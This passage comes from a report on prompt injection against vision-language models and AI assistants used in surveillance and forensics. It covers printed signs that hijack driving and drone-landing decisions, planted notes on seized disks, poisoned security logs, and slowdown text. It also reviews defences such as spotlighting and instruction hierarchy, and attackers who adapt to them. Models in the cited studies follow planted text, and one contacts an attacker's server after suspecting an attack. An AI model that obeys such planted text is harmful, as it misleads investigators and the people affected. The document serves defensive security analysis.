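| Drive | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |

The average with the text is 69%. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 95.5% for the police-car task, but the highest average in the results tables is 92.5%. InternVL2.5 gave the driving answer the attacker wanted a third of the time without the sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

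In the police-car task, the planted text falsely stated who owned the car, and the model had to answer a yes-or-no question. Real patrol cars carry similar lettering, so the model relied on a cue it was supposed to use, and a person might make the same mistake. The test measured false matches, so it doesn't show how often text could make the model reject a real patrol car.

The words mattered more than the colours. GPT-4o still accepted the wrong car 87% of the time when the text was plain black and white, but never when the words were poorly chosen, even with optimised colours. Burbano and colleagues assume that an attacker looking for effective words knows the system prompt and can practise on the same model. They also tried a computed pixel pattern on another model, LLaVA-1.6, in the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%.

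Printed signs also worked. Burbano and colleagues put a small robot vehicle behind another one, where the safe decision was to stop. GPT-4o told the robot to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the vehicle in front, and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one answer, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and warned of a collision, then gave the sign as its reason for proceeding. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that describes a scene accurately has made a sound decision.

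### One reading can outlast the sign

Systems that store what a model recognises can keep a mistake after the sign has left the camera's view. Iranmanesh and Liu demonstrated this in May 2026 with a simulated household robot that had to find an object and carry it somewhere else. They placed a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route. The caption-matching model CLIP scored how well a crop of each detected item matched the robot's goal. If the score was high enough, the software recorded the item as the goal in a map of the room.

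The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 attempts, or 68%. In several of those attempts, it passed the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, then returned to collect it because the map still listed the sticker as the goal. The software did not check the label again before each pickup. A surveillance system that stores a label or caption for later searches could carry an error into those searches in the same way.

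A stricter score threshold would not have solved the problem. Genuine targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as the genuine targets, so any threshold that excluded the stickers would also have excluded the objects the robot was meant to find.

The 68% figure comes from favourable conditions. The robot's original detector did not respond to text, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent systems that depend on it. They also put the stickers in prominent places, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. Of the 1,199 tasks, they used the 59 in which the robot could at least reach the delivery point when it was not under attack. Even so, the sticker had no effect in 19 attempts. They attribute this to the viewing angle, objects in the way and how much of the sticker the crop included.

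### Text that delays the answer

An attacker can also interfere with a live system by slowing it down. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (July 2026), Han, Wu and Chen looked for sign text that leads a model to reason at length before it answers. They added four such texts to 3,000 road photographs and timed three models, with three runs for each combination. The operator's prompt asked only for a one-sentence driving decision.

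Every text slowed all three models, raising response times to between 1.15 and 6.96 times normal. The largest increase was in Gemma 3, the model on which the researchers had developed the texts. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL took at most 3.11 times as long as usual. Random text changed response times by no more than 4%, so having more text to read did not cause the delay.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the images. In a separate comparison on 100 photographs, one of the texts made Gemma 3 take 16.75 times as long, a far greater slowdown than any text caused over the full set.

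Han and colleagues also printed text on an A3 sheet and put it 1.92 m from a robot's camera, which recorded at only 640 × 480 pixels. Response times rose to 4.74 times normal for Kimi-VL and about twice normal for the other two models. These figures are medians of three runs in one office, so they show that a printed sign can delay responses but not how often it would.

Suppose a live system samples one frame per second and normally needs half a second to process it. If a sign makes each answer take 4.74 times as long, the system needs about 2.4 seconds per frame. After a minute, it will have processed 25 of the 60 frames. The software either queues the rest, which delays any alert, or drops them. In a fail-open system with a time limit, a timeout has the same result as a wrong verdict. Limiting the answer to a few tokens would reduce the delay, but the operator would still have to decide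 what happens when the model reaches the limit without a verdict. For recorded footage, a slow answer mostly just uses extra computing time.

### How far the results apply to fixed cameras

Distance is the main reason to expect lower success rates on a typical street camera. In the navigation tests by Ling and colleagues, the vehicle could drive towards the sign, which made the text larger and clearer. With a fixed camera, the text has to be large or the person carrying it has to come close. A sign would have to measure about 2.2 by 1.5 m to look as large at 10 m as Han's A3 sheet did at 1.92 m. Compression could reduce the success rate further, but it was not among the five physical factors that Ling and colleagues varied.

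A fixed view also has advantages for an attacker. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing image, success with GPT-4o rose to 84% on those images but fell to 48% on new ones. Signs designed for several images worked about equally well on those images (73%) and on new ones (71%). A tailored sign is less useful against a drone because the drone's view changes constantly. A fixed camera records nearly the same background for months, so the 84% figure may be more relevant to it if the attacker can obtain similar images and test the same model.

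A sign can also keep working as the view changes. In a simulated flight with changing height, angle and light, the drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign and on the safe roof in every run without one. This is some evidence against treating frames as independent when estimating whether a sign could hide a whole incident. But the result concerns only one landing decision, and none of these studies measured how many alerts a system would still raise during a fight or a theft.

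The tasks also differ. A navigation system has to choose its next action, and following signs is part of driving. Acting on a sign is less relevant to judging whether a frame shows a fight, so instructions could be less effective in surveillance. However, Ling and colleagues found only a modest difference in simulation, with average success of 77% for questions about the scene and 83% for navigation. False claims may transfer to surveillance better than instructions do, because names on vehicles and uniforms are relevant to many surveillance questions.

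The age of the tested models adds uncertainty. Ling and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and early Gemini models, and Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. Newer models may be better at reading text and resisting it, so the old percentages can't predict how a current product will perform.

The results are most relevant where people or vehicles come within a few metres of the lens, such as at doorways, counters and vehicle gates, or in front of body-worn cameras. They are less relevant to a wide view of a street, unless the system crops and enlarges what it detects. To check a particular camera, an operator can hold up a sheet of harmless words in several sizes where people normally stand, record it by day and at night, and ask the model to transcribe the words from the image it actually receives. A written instruction is unlikely to work there at a size the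 model can't read. If the model can read the words, the operator still has to test whether planted text changes the verdict.

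## Text stored in records and seized files

Text in a stored record reaches the model through a search. Suppose someone reports a burglary through an online form and falsely adds that a blue van seen nearby belongs to a council contractor. Months later, an officer asks an investigation assistant which vehicles near the burglary deserve a closer look, and the assistant leaves the van off its list. The false sentence could have failed at any of the five steps needed to cause this omission.

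| Step | What has to happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The database stores the text in readable form | A length limit, a menu of fixed answers, or a clerk who rewords the report |
| Indexing | The software makes the text searchable | The software indexes only certain fields, or splits the record so that the claim and the van end up in different passages |
| Retrieval | A query ranks the record high enough to select it | Other records match better, or a date filter excludes it |
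| Reading | The software puts the passage in the model's input, beside the system prompt and the officer's question | The assistant lists the record without opening it, or a tool cuts it short |
| Conclusion | The model changes its answer because of the text | The model ignores the text or finds stronger evidence against it |

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates how text stored in a record can change an AI assistant's output. In the first demonstration, the planted text sat in a database field that a customer could fill in, such as feedback. When an employee asked for a summary of that customer's purchases, the software pasted the search result into the model's input, and the model wrote a phishing email instead. In a second demonstration, the assistant searched by meaning, so anyone who asked about a similar subject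 could retrieve the planted entry. Park gives no success rates, so the report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

Surveillance footage can also reach a model through retrieval. *ForeSea* (2026) describes a system that cuts recordings into clips of people, converts each clip into a vector and stores it with metadata. When a user searches the footage, the system then passes the closest matches to a video model with the user's question.

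### How the chances combine

The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, each calculated on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(E)\,P(X \mid E)\,P(R \mid E,X)\,P(L \mid E,X,R)\,P(C \mid E,X,R,L)$$

Here *E* is entry, *X* is indexing, *R* is retrieval, *L* is loading the text into the model's input and *C* is a changed conclusion. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 for these events, the product is about 0.08, so the attack succeeds in roughly 8% of searches. A tester who pastes the text directly into the model's input measures only the last factor and gets 40%.

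However, a record stays in the database after a search fails to find it. Suppose officers run ten different searches, each with the same independent 9.6% chance of completing the last three steps. The chance of at least one wrong conclusion is then 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.904¹⁰), or about 54%.

*The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, measured retrieval separately from the model's response. The project planted an instruction in a log of web traffic and had five small open models summarise suspicious events. An attack succeeded if the model passed on the attacker's contact address. With ten log entries to search, a single planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 100 entries, the success rate was zero because the search never retrieved the planted entry. Without the retrieval figures, a tester might have credited the models with resisting text they never received. With 50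 entries, the success rate was also zero, although the search retrieved the planted entry every time.

The factors also affect one another. When the project planted several copies among ten entries, the text reached the model every time, but the success rate fell to 13.6%. In the conditions the project describes in detail, the search found the planted text either always or never. Each condition may therefore be one search result repeated many times, in which case the 2,250 runs provide less evidence about retrieval than 2,250 independent searches would.

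*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same two stages with larger databases and newer models. The planted images contained small misleading edits instead of text, and the software searched model-written captions of the images. As the database grew from 1,000 to 30,000 images, the share of searches that retrieved the planted image fell from 93% to 80% with the best captioning model and from 81% to 57% with the worst. With 30,000 images, 40–65% of attacks succeeded from start to finish across the two search methods tested. The researchers built each image for a question they already knew, but a suspect can rarely know the question in advance. Planted text may also have little effect after it is retrieved, since *PIDP-Attack* (2026) reports that other passages in a long input can dilute it.

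### When a sign becomes a record

Captioning can copy text from a street scene into a database. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which tests how VLMs use stored images, instructs a captioning model to describe an image for someone who can't see it, including any visible text, names and numbers. This is sensible because a description of a shopfront is much less useful without the shop's name. But a model that copies every sign will also copy one placed by an attacker. In one version of the test, the caption replaces the image, so a model that reads the caption later can't check it against the image. Another version keeps both the caption and the image.

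Suppose a van falsely displays a contractor's name. The caption "a van with a contractor's name on its side" preserves the source of the claim, while "a contractor's van" makes the claim look like the system's own observation. An operator can check for this by captioning test footage that contains signs and counting how many captions attribute the words to the sign.

The OmniEye system for body-worn cameras writes its descriptions before anyone asks a question. It indexes them with a transcript of the audio, so words spoken near the microphone can also become searchable text. Keita and colleagues rank records by matching words, so once the model has copied a sign's wording, that wording also affects which searches find the footage.

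OmniEye links its records with cryptographic hashes, so a reviewer can detect later changes to a description. The hashes don't show whether the description was right when the model wrote it, and they would preserve an attacker's words like any others. The agent can re-run the model on at most six windows of footage per question, but its searches of stored records have no such limit. Unchecked descriptions can therefore influence which windows the agent re-examines.

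A sign could also keep footage out of a search. OmniEye gives each window an anomaly score and a category, from boring to essential viewing, and officers can filter by either. If a sign lowered both, a filtered search might never return the window, and the agent would have no reason to examine it again. Keita and colleagues attach several other signals to each window so that an important event can usually be found in more than one way. But the same model produces all these signals from the same footage, so one sign might affect several of them.

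Checking captions for suspicious text can also miss altered images. The edits that Liang and colleagues made were often too small to affect the caption, so it looked harmless. The edits took effect when a later question directed the model's attention to the altered part of the image.

### A planted note on a seized disk

A suspect who expects a search can write text for the software that will examine the seized device. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes two methods, altering evidence and planting an injected instruction. A suspect who alters evidence changes what the material appears to show, for instance by editing a timestamp, inventing a chat or planting a genuine receipt to support a false alibi. The model works normally but reaches the wrong conclusion, as a human examiner might.

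The same line of text can be a claim or an instruction, depending on who reads it. If a file states that somebody has already ruled it irrelevant, a human examiner will probably treat this as a claim to check, but a model may follow it as an order. Breitinger and colleagues argue that a defender can't tell from the wording alone which will happen, or therefore which countermeasure applies. Evidence can also be altered without adding a false statement, for example by putting a genuine receipt in a misleading place.

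The first experiment used a disk image, which is a copy of a storage device, containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text file. The file imitated the output of an automated picture classifier. It labeled the animals as triceratopses and included an instruction to discard the earlier label. The researchers did not try to hide the file. They loaded the disk image into Autopsy, a forensic analysis program, and connected Autopsy to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model running on a local computer. The model could search and read the case but could not change it.

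When the researchers asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. Gemma 4 12B can process images, but the connection to Autopsy returned every file as text, so the model never received the photographs. It had to choose between file names containing the word "rhino" and a note presented as a correction to the label.

The result is less dramatic than it first appears because the question was about how the pictures were classified, and the note was written as a record of that classification. The model also disclosed the note, so an attentive examiner could have opened the photographs and seen the mistake. Breitinger and colleagues still count the attack as a success because the model did not give a warning specific enough to point the examiner to the error. The note combined a false claim with an instruction, so the experiment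 doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

The attack also worked on Gemma 4 26B and Ministral 3 8B. The researchers' wider testing included three other models, two from the Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but they report no success with this attack on any of them. Two further experiments, in which planted notes made a model write a file and contact an outside server, worked on two of those three models.

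Getting the model to find the note was often harder than getting it to follow the note. On small disk images and full copies of Windows systems, some attempts failed because the model never opened the note or never found the photographs. The attacks also succeeded less often against larger models. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that the attacks work within a narrow range of ability, where a model can find the note but cannot recognise the deception.

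Each experiment the paper describes is a single live run, so the results don't establish how often the attacks succeed. One success is compatible with a success rate of 20% or 90%.

The researchers then gave two models a tool for opening images. Gemma 4 12B reversed its original result and reported that the note contradicted the photographs, but the attack still worked on the other model. Access to the original evidence is worth providing, but this test is too small to predict how often it would help.

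### When text outweighs a picture the model can see

A larger study suggests that access to the picture often doesn't stop a model from being misled by text. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 920 that all eleven of their VLMs answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a particular wrong answer while the picture remained available. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, which is equivalent to a verdict flip rate of about 48%.

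Models varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85% of its correct answers, GPT-4o 70% and GPT-4o mini 16%. The style of the message also mattered. GPT-4o kept 26% of its correct answers when the message simply insisted on a wrong one, but 80–87% when it used false reasoning, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, keeping 59% after insistence and 11% after false reasoning. A buyer who tested only one style could easily rank these two models in the wrong order.

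Persuasion could also leave a model confident in a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested InternVL3-8B, which started with almost no confidence in the wrong answers. After up to four messages, 29% of the answers it had changed were in the highest confidence band. A confidence filter like VESSI's might well let these through.

The 48% figure isn't an estimate for police records, because the misleading text came from the user, whom models learn to trust and help. A retrieved record should carry less authority. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning and required answers in a fixed format.

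### Poisoned security logs

Text in a retrieved record can have a similar effect. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies the logs that security teams use to detect intrusions into computer networks. An intruder writes part of such a log by sending traffic, because the software records the web addresses and usernames that the intruder's computer submits.

For each test, the researchers generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and planted text in one field of each attack entry. They then had GPT-4o mini classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The table gives the results without added defences.

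| Planted text | Attacks labelled benign | Misleading summaries | Recommendations to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to disregard earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority with a requested label | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the system's own formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are a rough control. GPT-4o mini labelled none of the attacks benign when they carried a direct order or disguised text, so it could evidently recognise them, and the 68% in the second row is hard to explain as ordinary error. The entries still contained the signs of an attack, unlike in the rhinoceros test, where the model couldn't see the photographs.

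The summaries in the 96% cell left out the attack, played it down or implied that nobody needed to act. None explicitly labelled the entry benign, so a monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them. This result is probably the most relevant to an investigation assistant, because a case note is a summary and an officer may have no reason to look for what it omits.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier prompt-injection studies. It predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks in the classification task, but they hid none from the real model. Defences designed for the best-known injection would have done little against the ones that worked in this study. Adding defences reduced the average success rate across all injections and tasks from 27% to 12% at best.

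The experiment tested only the last step of the path, since every planted text went straight to the model without a search. The logs were synthetic, and the only model was GPT-4o mini, which was also the least resistant of the eleven that Zhang and colleagues tested. A stronger model might resist the planted text much better.

### Code reviewers that resisted planted comments

The best evidence that planted claims can fail comes from software security, where a dishonest programmer can add a comment to code saying that a dangerous section has already passed a security check. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and gave them to eight models with and without such comments. Five of the models were commercial, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and three were open.

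The comments made no statistically significant difference to any model's detection rate. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which had the lowest rate without comments, went from 53% to 58%. More elaborate deceptions, tested on 30 of the programs, worked no better than simple ones.

One likely reason is that a reviewer can check a comment against the code next to it. In the rhinoceros test, the model had no similar way to check the note until the researchers gave it access to the images. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o mini could see the attacks in the security logs and still labelled many of them benign. The strength of the models and the wording of the planted text probably matter too.

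Thornton's results also suggest that verdict flip rates can include random variation between runs. Llama 3.3 70B found 72 of the vulnerabilities without comments and missed 12 of those when the comments were present, a flip rate of 17%. But it also found 11 that it had missed without them. Most of these changes were probably random, so a tester should repeat the clean run and measure how often verdicts change without planted text.

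The study tested 100 programs with one run per condition, so it could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Thornton counted a vulnerability as detected if the answer contained certain keywords, some of which a model could have copied from the misleading comment. He found one such case in an audit of 14 answers, which suggests the problem was small but doesn't rule out a larger one.

More importantly, Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them in response to the models' answers. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) let an attacker make such revisions and got more than 90% of vulnerabilities past each of four review systems, although those systems used smaller or older models. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports a similar effect with misleading descriptions of code changes. In its test of the review tool CodeRabbit, all but one vulnerability got through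 after repeated revision. In the remaining case, CodeRabbit flagged the same dangerous command every time, regardless of the description.

A suspect can't revise a note after police have seized the phone. But Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial forensic product comes with the same prompts and workflows for every customer, so a suspect with access to a copy could test notes on it beforehand. The suspect would still have to guess the product, its version and the examiner's question. That may not be very difficult if the product is common and the question is predictable, such as whether the phone contains pictures of weapons.

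## What a fixed system prompt can and cannot do

A common defence is to fix the system prompt, so that the model receives the same instructions before every frame or record and no user can edit them. This ensures that the model receives exactly the words the operator wrote, but it doesn't determine how far the model prioritises them over text in the frames or records. A suspect who can't edit the prompt may still be able to plant a note that the model follows instead.

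In the earlier formula for the model's answer, fixing the prompt holds *s* constant but leaves the image *v* and the records *r* open to attackers. Someone who wants a particular answer *y*\* then looks for the record that makes it most likely:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; p(y^{*} \mid s, q, v, r)$$

For a sign in front of a camera, the attacker searches over *v* instead. The highest probability the attacker can reach depends on the model's training and the prompt's contents, not on whether *s* is constant.

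### Protecting the prompt and its labels

Ordinary software security can mostly protect the prompt's integrity. An operator can store the prompt where users can't write to it and log a cryptographic hash of it with every verdict, so an auditor can confirm which wording the model received. The reporters who recovered Flock's prompts learned something that would help an attacker, but a leak doesn't break integrity because reading a prompt doesn't change it.

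An attacker may not need to edit the prompt if planted text can pass as part of it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that developers train models to give more weight to text inside the tags that mark the system prompt and the user's question, so text wrongly placed inside those tags gains that weight too. The paper cites an attack called ChatInject, which forges tags inside a tool's output to make it look more privileged. Software that builds the model's input therefore has to neutralise any such tags in a record before adding it. This secures the real tags, but a model can still mistake ordinary text for a privileged message because of its style, as the role-confusion experiments showed.

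### Warning the model about the material

The simplest way to strengthen the prompt's authority is to state in it that the material is evidence and that the model must not follow instructions in it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested such a warning at Microsoft. They generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the assigned task and reply with a single keyword. When asked to summarise the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the planted instruction in about 60% of cases, and the warning made almost no difference. The warning helped an older model, text-davinci-003, somewhat more, but many attacks still succeeded.

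A warning can cover text in images as easily as text in files, but its effect on images is just as uneven. In the 2024 study of GPT-4V, a warning stopped most of the hijacking, a far larger improvement than Hines and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Breitinger and colleagues describe such a warning for forensic work as easy to add but variable in its effect.

The warning needs careful wording because the same sentence can be an instruction in one setting and evidence in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formalizes this by giving each message an instruction component and a data component, both of which depend on the context. An order in a dispatch log for officers to check the back door is, to the model, a fact about the incident. If the prompt told the model to disregard all instructions in the log, the model could omit that fact from the case note. It would be better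 for the prompt to have the model report such text and its source without acting on it.

In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, presented at a remote-sensing congress in July 2026, Gao, Cumming and colleagues show why an average can make a prompt look safer than it is. They built a chat assistant that turns a user's request into a query to a catalogue of satellite images. Another model played a hostile user, adjusting its approach over five turns, and a third scored each attack from 0 to 1, with 0.8 as the threshold for success. The assistant resisted attacks better with safety instructions in its system prompt than without them.

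With those instructions in place, at least half of the attempts to corrupt the assistant's queries failed completely (median score 0). The mean score was 0.091 and the maximum was 1.0. In rare cases, the attacker posed as an engineer and got the assistant to add settings that would override filters and suppress warnings. The earliest full success of this kind came on the fourth turn, so a test with only one message per attack would have missed it.

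These attackers were chat users, whom the assistant was supposed to help, and they knew the format of its queries. A suspect who leaves a note for the system to read is not a user and cannot reply to it. But an investigation system may process thousands of records, and a failure too rare to affect the average can still damage a case. Gao and colleagues also tested a separate filter, which stopped every attack but made conversation too rigid for their purposes.

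### Marking what the model should not trust

Spotlighting, the method that Hines and colleagues proposed, changes the untrusted text itself so that the model can recognise it throughout. They tested three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** puts a marker between all the words, so that every part of the document carries the sign of its origin.
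- **Encoding** converts the document into another notation, such as base64, which a capable model can decode while it works.

In each case the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote summaries, delimiters halved the attack success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. The paper's headline claim, that the rate fell from over 50% to below 2%, fits the encoding results best, since datamarking still left it at 8% when GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions about a document. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, while GPT-4 performed well.

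All these models date from 2023, and the attacks were variations on one simple idea. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. That rule is easy to apply, but it would not count an attack that made a model leave an incriminating message out of a summary.

Spotlighting suits retrieved records and captions that quote a sign, because both are text that an operator can mark. The camera frame itself contains no text string in which to insert markers. A border would only mark the whole picture as untrusted, which the operator can already do in the prompt. Software could extract the sign's text, mark it and add it to the input, but the model would still receive the original lettering in the image.

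The method may also fail to carry over to camera frames because it seems to depend mainly on disrupting text tokens. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts markers into emails every eight characters. Further experiments indicated that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as something to follow. A VLM receives a sign as image patches, so there are no text tokens to break up. An operator could disrupt the lettering with lines or blur, but that would also make number plates and shop names harder to read. Removing only the suspicious text requires a filter, which raises separate problems.

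### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can also build the priority into the model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user second and tool output last. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples with planted instructions, where the correct answer was the one the model would have given without the planted text. They also included harmless user instructions that the model should follow, because a model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be little use. Even so, the trained model sometimes refused reasonable requests.

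Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's more recent work on the same idea, write the ranking as a rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and *C*ᵢ the set of answers that would satisfy the source ranked *i*. Working down from the highest rank:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this leaves at least one answer} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

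A lower-ranked instruction applies only if it is compatible with every instruction ranked above it. Under this rule, a carelessly written system prompt can let text in the frame determine the answer to a surveillance question. Suppose the prompt says only that the model must answer Yes or No, and a sign in the frame asks for No. The two instructions are compatible, so the model may answer No whatever the frame shows. If the prompt also requires the answer to match the visible events, and the frame shows a fight, only Yes satisfies the operator. The sign then conflicts with the prompt, and the model should ignore it.

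Wallace and colleagues chose a stricter policy for cases like this, under which the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or a tool's output. They argued that a model doing a narrow task, such as summarising a text, should not follow instructions in that text. Reaching a surveillance verdict is at least as narrow a task, so an operator can put this policy in the prompt rather than leave the model to work out whether the text on a sign conflicts with its task.

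Ranking instructions doesn't protect against false claims. A note saying that a van belongs to a contractor doesn't restrict which answers the model may give, so the ranking rule has nothing to discard. But the note changes which answer the model treats as correct, so the model may follow the operator's instructions and still return the wrong verdict.

Where the software places untrusted material also matters. In Hines and colleagues' example prompts, the untrusted document arrives in a system message, so a model trained to prioritize system messages would give it the highest rank. Wallace and colleagues recommend putting the task in the system message and third-party text elsewhere. Camera frames often arrive in the user's message, next to the officer's question. If the model treats the text on a sign as part of that message, the text has the same rank as the question. Moving the question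 into the system prompt would separate the two, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model gives the question priority.

### Does the ranking apply to text in pictures?

Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, tested whether training on text carries over to images. Each of their 7,192 training examples paired a system instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs, with a user request that either was consistent with it or conflicted with it. In one version of the training set, they turned the user requests into images of text. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on text, on images or on a mixture, and tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests.

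The table gives the attack success rates. In every row except the first, the system prompt contained safety rules and an instruction to apply them to text in images.

| Version | Request in the image, 4B model | Request in the image, 8B model | Request split between image and text, 4B model | Request split between image and text, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0% | 4.2% | 29.0% | 13.2% |
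| With the safety prompt | 13.8% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Trained on text | 9.8% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained on pictures | 8.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Trained on both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The system prompt alone was enough to protect the larger model when the whole request appeared in the image. When the request was split between image and text, the prompt did little for either model, and training helped much more. Training on text partly carried over to attacks that used images, and adding pictures to the training usually improved the result, but some of those pictures had to contain requests that conflicted with the system prompt. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained the smaller model only on pictures whose requests agreed with the system prompt, split requests still succeeded 22.6% of the time.

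Repeated attempts raised the success rates. With three tries per request, the split attack succeeded against the prompted 8B model in 20.4% of cases and against the version trained on both in 7.0%. A sign that stays in a camera's view also gives an attacker many tries.

These figures are better evidence of whether a ranking can apply to text in images than of how often a sign would change a verdict. The system prompt told the models to treat text in images as the user's own input, so the models were refusing text because it was harmful, not because a stranger had written it. The images showed clean black type with no surrounding scene. An automated judge scored the answers and agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

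Recognising a conflict was also not enough to resolve it, so an operator can't count a suspicious remark in the model's reasoning as a successful defence. On the split attack, 95% of the prompted 8B model's reasoning traces explicitly addressed how the system prompt related to the user's request, but the attack still succeeded 11.4% of the time. In Breitinger and colleagues' experiment with an outside server, the model likewise considered that the planted note might be an attack, then contacted the server anyway.

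### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of the low success rates above come from attacks that the researchers wrote before seeing how the defence responded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who kept revising their text. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants, and they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

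On AgentDojo, a test set for AI agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting. An automated search that used feedback from earlier attempts raised the rate above 95%, and did equally well against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request, but without success rates, these counts don't show which defence was harder to beat.

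Two methods of training models to separate instructions from data, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, did no better. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, mostly by imitating a system message inside the data. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack's success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

The spotlighting result may not apply equally to every version of the method. Nasr and colleagues describe it as using delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against because anyone who learns the markers can copy them. Random markers would prevent that, since an attacker has about one chance in 916 million of guessing five characters drawn from 62 letters and digits. But the attacks that beat these prompts were the same kinds that worked without them. One presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's. A random marker would probably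 not stop that attack, because it doesn't depend on copying the marker.

Guo and colleagues offer the best evidence that a trained defense can resist attacks better. They trained GPT-5 Mini against another model that revised its attacks during training, whereas StruQ and MetaSecAlign used attacks prepared in advance. They then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when a second check examined each answer. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original.

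Those tasks mostly tested conflicts with a user, not planted records. The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside test, CyberSecEval 2. When Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, so a perfect score on a fixed test is weak evidence of security.

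The attacks in these tests were text messages, so the scores don't cover signs or screenshots. Developers also publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. If a system card gives a single injection rate, a buyer should ask whether it includes text in images and whether the attackers could revise their text after each failure.

### One prompt for every customer

These adaptive results apply more closely to a police system when the attacker can practise. Someone who can run the same model with the same prompt at home can discard the notes that fail and plant the one that works. If a suspect plants one note and never learns how the model responded, the attempt is closer to a fixed attack, and a defended model may follow only a few per cent of those.

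Forensic vendors ship the same prompts to every customer, so an attacker can practice against them. Breitinger and colleagues argue that an attacker who guesses the right product can learn nearly as much as an insider, and that this problem has no equivalent in older ways of defeating forensic tools. That claim seems a little strong, since people have long been able to study forensic software for exploitable bugs, and their own paper cites an attack on Cellebrite's phone-extraction tools. But a vendor can usually fix a reported bug, whereas blocking one successful injected note gives little assurance that a reworded version will fail.

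When laboratories share a prompt, one person can also test an attack and pass the text on, and it may then work in every laboratory that runs the same release. But vendors are likely to change their prompts between releases, so a note that worked in testing may fail by the time an examiner opens the phone. A hosted service is harder to practise on than a local copy, as long as outsiders can't get an account.

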